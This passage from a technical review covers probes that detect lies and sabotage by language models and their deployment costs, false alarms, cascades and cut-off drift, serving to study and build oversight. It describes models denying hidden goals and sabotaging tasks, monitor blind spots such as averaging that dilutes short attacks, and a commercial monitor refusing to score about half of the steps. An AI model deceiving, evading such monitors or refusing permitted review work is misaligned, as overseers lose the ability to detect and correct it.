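| Trained on role-play, full activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test dataset, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

Probes whose components were chosen using test labels performed nearly as well as those trained on the test datasets. The ordinary role-play probe already scored 0.874 on the remaining insider-trading dataset, which left little room for improvement. All these probes are linear, so each is a single direction. The role-play data therefore contained enough information to find a good direction for each new dataset, but ordinary fitting produced a different one.

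Anyone with labels for the new kind of deception could train on them, so this search is mainly a way to diagnose the failure. A usable method has to choose components without those labels, and simple rules for doing so didn't work on these two datasets. Choosing the components with the most variance did much worse than the search, and choosing those with the largest weights in the role-play probe did about as well as using the full activation.

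The language-model rating described earlier partly worked. It closed 78% of the gap to the label-guided search on the insider-trading report but only 25% on deliberate underperformance. GPT-5 mini used the eight role-plays at either extreme of each component to describe it, and rated it from 1 to 10. No component scored above 6, and the probe used the 19 that scored 6 in both runs.

The descriptions help explain both results. One highly rated component contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details, which could plausibly matter in many situations. Another was rated only 3 because it seemed to distinguish talk of illness and medical leave from talk of projects, yet the label-guided search had chosen it for both datasets in the table. A description based on role-plays can therefore miss what a component does elsewhere.

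The evidence comes from one model and one training set, so it doesn't establish that this method works generally. But the method takes little effort to try. A builder can remove the components that appear to encode vocabulary or format, refit the probe, and test it on a dataset that wasn't used to choose which components to remove.

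## What it costs to run the detectors on live traffic

A detector that does well on unfamiliar lies still has to run on every reply the model writes. The operator pays for the detector's arithmetic, for moving and storing activations, and for people to review the alarms. Each new model also requires labels and retraining, and detectors that use follow-up questions need extra passes through the model. Arithmetic is by far the smallest of these costs. Reviewing alarms is probably the largest, because nearly all replies are honest and even a good detector flags some of them.

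### Arithmetic and memory

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) fitted two kinds of linear probe to Qwen2.5 7B, a model with about 7.6 billion weights. One reads the last token at a single layer and has 3,584 weights. The other reads every token at all 28 layers and has 100,352 weights (28 × 3,584).

The model and the probes each do roughly two operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition. The model therefore does about 15.2 billion operations per token, and the all-layer probe adds about 200,000, or 0.0013%. A hundred such probes would add 0.13%.

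More elaborate probes use more compute, but still not much. The axial probe of Hollinsworth and colleagues passes each token through a small transformer. On Qwen3.5 397B, this takes roughly 100 million operations per token, excluding the attention between tokens. The model itself uses 17 billion weights per token, or about 34 billion operations, so the probe adds around 0.3%. The probe's attention step compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the compute for that step grows with the square of the reply's length. The compute for their EFC probe grows only in proportion to the length.

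Memory is a bigger problem. Saving the 16-bit activations from all 28 layers of Qwen2.5 7B takes 28 × 3,584 × 2 bytes = 200,704 bytes, or about 0.2 MB, per token. A conversation of 10,000 tokens takes about 2 GB, and a server handles many conversations at once.

A monitor can avoid this by scoring each token as the model produces it and then discarding the activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a probe for Anthropic's Claude models that keeps a single number between tokens, an exponential moving average of the scores:

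new average = α × token score + (1 − α) × old average

With α = 0.5 and a starting value of 0, token scores of 0, 4, 4 and 0 give averages of 0, 2, 3 and 1.5. The monitor can stop the reply as soon as the average crosses the cut-off.

Attention pooling looks harder to stream, because every new token changes the weights of all the earlier ones. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, show that it takes only two stored numbers per attention head: the weighted average so far, *A*, and the sum of the unnormalized weights, *Z*. When a token arrives with attention score *s* and value *v*, the updates are

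*Z*_new = *Z* + e^*s*

*A*_new = *A* + (e^*s* / *Z*_new)(*v* − *A*)

Both systems detect misuse, not deception. Kramár and colleagues look for requests to help with cyberattacks, and Cunningham and colleagues look for conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their findings about compute also apply to lie detection, since a probe of a given size needs the same compute whatever it is trained to detect. Their accuracy and false-alarm rates don't transfer, because a request for a nerve agent is usually visible in the text, while a lie may not be.

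Storage matters more during training, when a builder wants to reuse the same activations many times. For 100,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, Qwen2.5 7B produces about 0.7 TB of activations at one layer and 20 TB at all layers. This difference in size probably explains why the two teams give opposite advice. Kramár and colleagues, who probe one layer, store the activations on disk so that they can try new designs quickly. Cunningham and colleagues, who probe all layers, recompute the activations each time because moving them takes far longer than regenerating them. They still use all layers because probes on fewer layers always let more attacks through.

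### Follow-up questions

A probe that reads the model's answer to "did you lie?" needs the model to process the question and the answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested three questions with two supplied answers each, which added six branches after every step an agent took. A deployed monitor would need only one question, so it would add two branches.

Models normally cache intermediate results for the text so far, so the model should only have to process a branch's own tokens. If a step has 500 tokens and each branch adds 25, the two branches add 10% to the tokens the model processes. That takes little compute compared with running a second model, but thousands of times as much as a linear probe.

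The cache helps only if the text before the question stays the same. By default, the chat templates of Qwen3.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3 delete the model's earlier reasoning when a new user message arrives. The text before the follow-up question then no longer matches the cache, so the model has to process much of the conversation again.

An operator could keep the reasoning instead, at least on a large model. When Hollinsworth and colleagues kept it on Nemotron-3 Ultra, the probes' AUROCs on SHADE-Arena changed by less than 0.02. On the much smaller Nemotron-3 Nano, the AUROCs fell by 0.13 to 0.17.

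Follow-up questions also work only after the model has finished its reply or action, so they can't stop a lie partway through, as a streaming probe can.

### Labels and retraining

Wu and Wei point out that each new model and each new kind of harm needs its own probe. A direction fitted to one model has no meaning in another model's activations. The builder can reuse labels that come from the transcript alone, like those on the 163,016 examples that Hollinsworth and colleagues collected, but has to question each new model again to get the other labels. Larger models tend to need fewer labels, according to Wu and Wei.

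Reusing training settings across models can reduce the work of tuning probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose the settings for their four probe designs on Qwen3.5 397B, then repeated the search on Kimi K3 and Nemotron-3 Ultra. The original settings were the best or second best in seven of the eight combinations of model and design.

An ensemble of specialists needs more upkeep than a single probe. Natarajan and colleagues could train a specialist from one pair of instructions, but checking that it still works on a new model takes labelled examples of the kind of lie it detects, so sixteen specialists need sixteen test sets.

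Retraining the monitored model is another matter, since training a model against a detector may teach it to avoid detection.

### Most alarms are false

Suppose a model writes a million replies and one in 10,000 is deceptive. A detector with 94% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 94 of the 100 lies. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 honest replies, which is 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

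94 / (94 + 9,999) = 0.9%

If a reviewer needs five minutes per alarm, a million replies take about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks, to find 94 lies.

These assumptions are optimistic. Hollinsworth and colleagues reached 94% recall on one model's denials of a hidden goal, but only at a 2% false-positive rate. Their EFC probe's recall on sabotage by Qwen3.5 397B in SHADE-Arena was 94% at 5% false positives, 83% at 2% and 73% at 1%. They set the cut-offs for these false-positive rates on the same steps they tested, so error rates in use could be higher.

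At 94% recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half the alarms to be real. Showing that a detector's rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 honest replies without a single alarm, because if it raises no alarm on *n* honest replies, we can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below about 3/*n*.

Agents make the problem worse because a monitor scores every step. False alarms add up across steps, as they do across detectors when any one detector can raise the alarm. Honest runs of Qwen3.5 397B averaged about 31 steps in SHADE-Arena and 78 in BashArena, a larger set of tasks in which some agents sabotage a computer system. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, an honest run would average about 0.3 false alarms in SHADE-Arena and 0.8 in BashArena. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false positives may be a problem in realistic use.

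### Letting a cheap probe decide what a costly model reads

A cascade reduces the number of false alarms that reach people. A detector that needs little compute scores everything, and a more accurate one that needs more compute examines only what the first one flags. The first detector can then have a low cut-off, because its false positives use some computing time but don't block a user or occupy a reviewer.

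If the cheap detector costs *c* per reply, the expensive one costs *C*, and a fraction *f* of replies goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

*c* + *f* × *C*

Cunningham and colleagues built several versions of such a system. They started with the design in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which uses one language model to check prompts and another to check replies. They then tried a single classifier that reads the prompt and reply together, a cascade of two classifiers, and finally a cascade that starts with a linear probe on all layers.

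| System | Computing cost relative to the starting point | Production traffic refused | Serious successful attacks per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier reading both | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

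The compute formula explains the drop between the bottom two rows. Suppose the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per reply. The small classifier uses about a third as much and passes on about 10% of traffic, so that cascade uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5%, so its cascade uses about 0.055 units. The ratio is about 8, which matches the table. Cascading produced only part of the earlier savings. Newer classifiers and a more efficient implementation by themselves cut the larger classifier's compute to about a third.

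The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of traffic. The attack rate in the bottom row is based on a single success in about 198,000 attempts. At the rate in the row above, we would expect between one and two successes, so the table doesn't show that the probe made the system harder to attack. It does show a very large saving with no obvious loss.

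In the second stage, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. On about 7,000 attempted attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's than the small classifier's scores did, and combining the probe with the larger classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. The team chose the weights on the same data it tested on, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and larger classifier. This suggests that adding a detector that reads text may improve a probe-based ensemble more than adding another probe.

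Kramár and colleagues use two cut-offs on the probe's score. Their cascade passes requests below the lower one, flags those above the higher one, and sends only the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is asked whether the request is an attack. The cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. Its error was lowest when the probe sent about 8% of requests to Flash, and rose when it sent more, because Flash makes mistakes that the probe doesn't. But the error bars overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. For lies, it seems safer to send every high score to the second stage, as Cunningham and colleagues do, since most high scores would come from honest replies.

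#### A cascade for lies

Suppose we apply this to deception, with a looser cut-off that gives the probe 94% recall and 5% false positives. Suppose also that the second detector confirms 80% of the lies it sees and wrongly confirms 1% of the honest replies. In a million replies with 100 lies, the probe passes on 94 lies and 49,995 honest replies, and the second detector confirms 75 of those lies and 500 of those honest replies. Reviewers now get 575 alarms, of which 13% are real, compared with 10,093 alarms and 0.9% before. However, the system misses 19 more lies, and an expensive model has to read 5% of the traffic.

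The assumed 1% is the weak point, because a second detector may well flag the same honest replies that the probe wrongly flags, such as frank discussions of fraud. The cascade also misses any lie that the probe scores too low to pass on.

A second stage that reads only text may also wrongly clear lies that can't be detected from the transcript, such as a false denial of a hidden goal. To catch these, it needs other evidence, such as a probe's score on a follow-up question or a neutral test of what the model believes.

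Hollinsworth and colleagues also had problems using commercial models as readers. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to score about half of the steps Qwen3.5 397B took after it had begun its hidden task, and about 5% of the other steps. Counting refusals as alarms flags that half, but then the false-positive rate can't go below about 5%. On BashArena, no cut-off could bring the false-positive rate of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol down to 1%, because it gave many harmless steps its maximum score and its provider blocked some requests.

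To save money, the same team had its external text monitors score only every fourth step on BashArena, plus the last one. A cascade could spend the same budget on the steps with the highest probe scores.

### Cut-offs drift

The operator has to keep checking the cut-off after deployment, because honest traffic changes. Kramár and colleagues show that a change in prompt length alone can make the cut-off badly wrong. They used short prompts to train most of their probes and to choose the cut-offs. They then tested the probes on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, made by adding large amounts of code to ordinary requests or attacks.

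| Detector | False positives, short | False positives, long | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 14% | 99% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11% | 2% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0% | 10% | 88% |
| Attention probe, highest 10-token window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 9% | 3% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9% | 1% |
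| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% | 9% | 6% |

Averaging the probe's scores across a text dilutes a short attack until the probe misses it. Taking the highest score instead causes more false alarms on longer texts, because they contain more harmless passages that might score highly. If 1% of harmless 1,000-token texts exceed the cut-off somewhere, and a 10,000-token text behaves like ten independent ones, then about 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of the longer texts will exceed it. A monitor that stops a reply as soon as the moving average of its scores crosses the cut-off has the same problem.

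Drift has causes other than length. The probe in the second row also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about computer security, compared with 17% of harmless short requests on the subject.

Training on long prompts fixed the length problem but made training 22 times more expensive, largely because the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory. The probe in the fourth row performed almost as well without any long training data. It takes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. No design was best on every test, and Kramár and colleagues conclude that a monitor needs both a suitable design and varied training data.

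Drift can also make a detector flag less traffic than intended. Cunningham and colleagues set the cut-offs of their two earliest systems to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. On production traffic, those systems refused only 0.073% and 0.038%. Looser cut-offs could have caught more attacks while staying within the 0.1% target.

#### Resetting one detector

The simplest repair is to reset the detector's 1% cut-off on recent traffic. This needs no labels as long as lies are rare. If one reply in 10,000 is a lie, lies make up at most 1% of the replies it flags, so they barely affect the cut-off.

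This method is risky because it holds the alarm rate constant whatever the model does. Suppose the model begins to lie in 2% of its replies, and every lie scores higher than every honest reply. The new cut-off then falls in the middle of the lies, so the detector misses half of them while the alarm rate stays at 1%. An operator should investigate a rise in alarms before moving the cut-off, and keep a separate set of recent replies that people have checked and found honest.

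The sample also has to be large enough. With 10,000 replies, about 100 exceed a 1% cut-off, give or take 10, so the true rate is probably between 0.8% and 1.2%. With 1,000 replies, it could easily be from 0.4% to 1.6%. Separate cut-offs for short and long conversations would correct much of the drift in the table, but each one needs its own sample of this size.

#### Resetting many

With several detectors, resetting only the cut-off on the combined score can hide a fault in one of them. In the earlier comparison of rules, sixteen independent specialists with a common cut-off on the highest score caught about 61% of lies with 1% false positives. If a change in traffic raised one specialist's scores on honest replies by one standard deviation, the total false-positive rate would rise to 2.2%, and more than half of the false alarms would come from that specialist.

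Raising the common cut-off brings the total back to 1%, but the fifteen working specialists then catch only about 51% of the lies they are meant to detect. Rescaling the faulty specialist's scores so that those for honest replies again have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 restores the original 61%. The operator should therefore track each detector's scores separately, rescale any that have shifted, and only then reset the common cut-off.

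This takes two numbers per detector and no labelled lies, but it can't repair an inverted detector. The operator needs fresh examples of lies for each detector to do that, which makes a large ensemble laborious to maintain.
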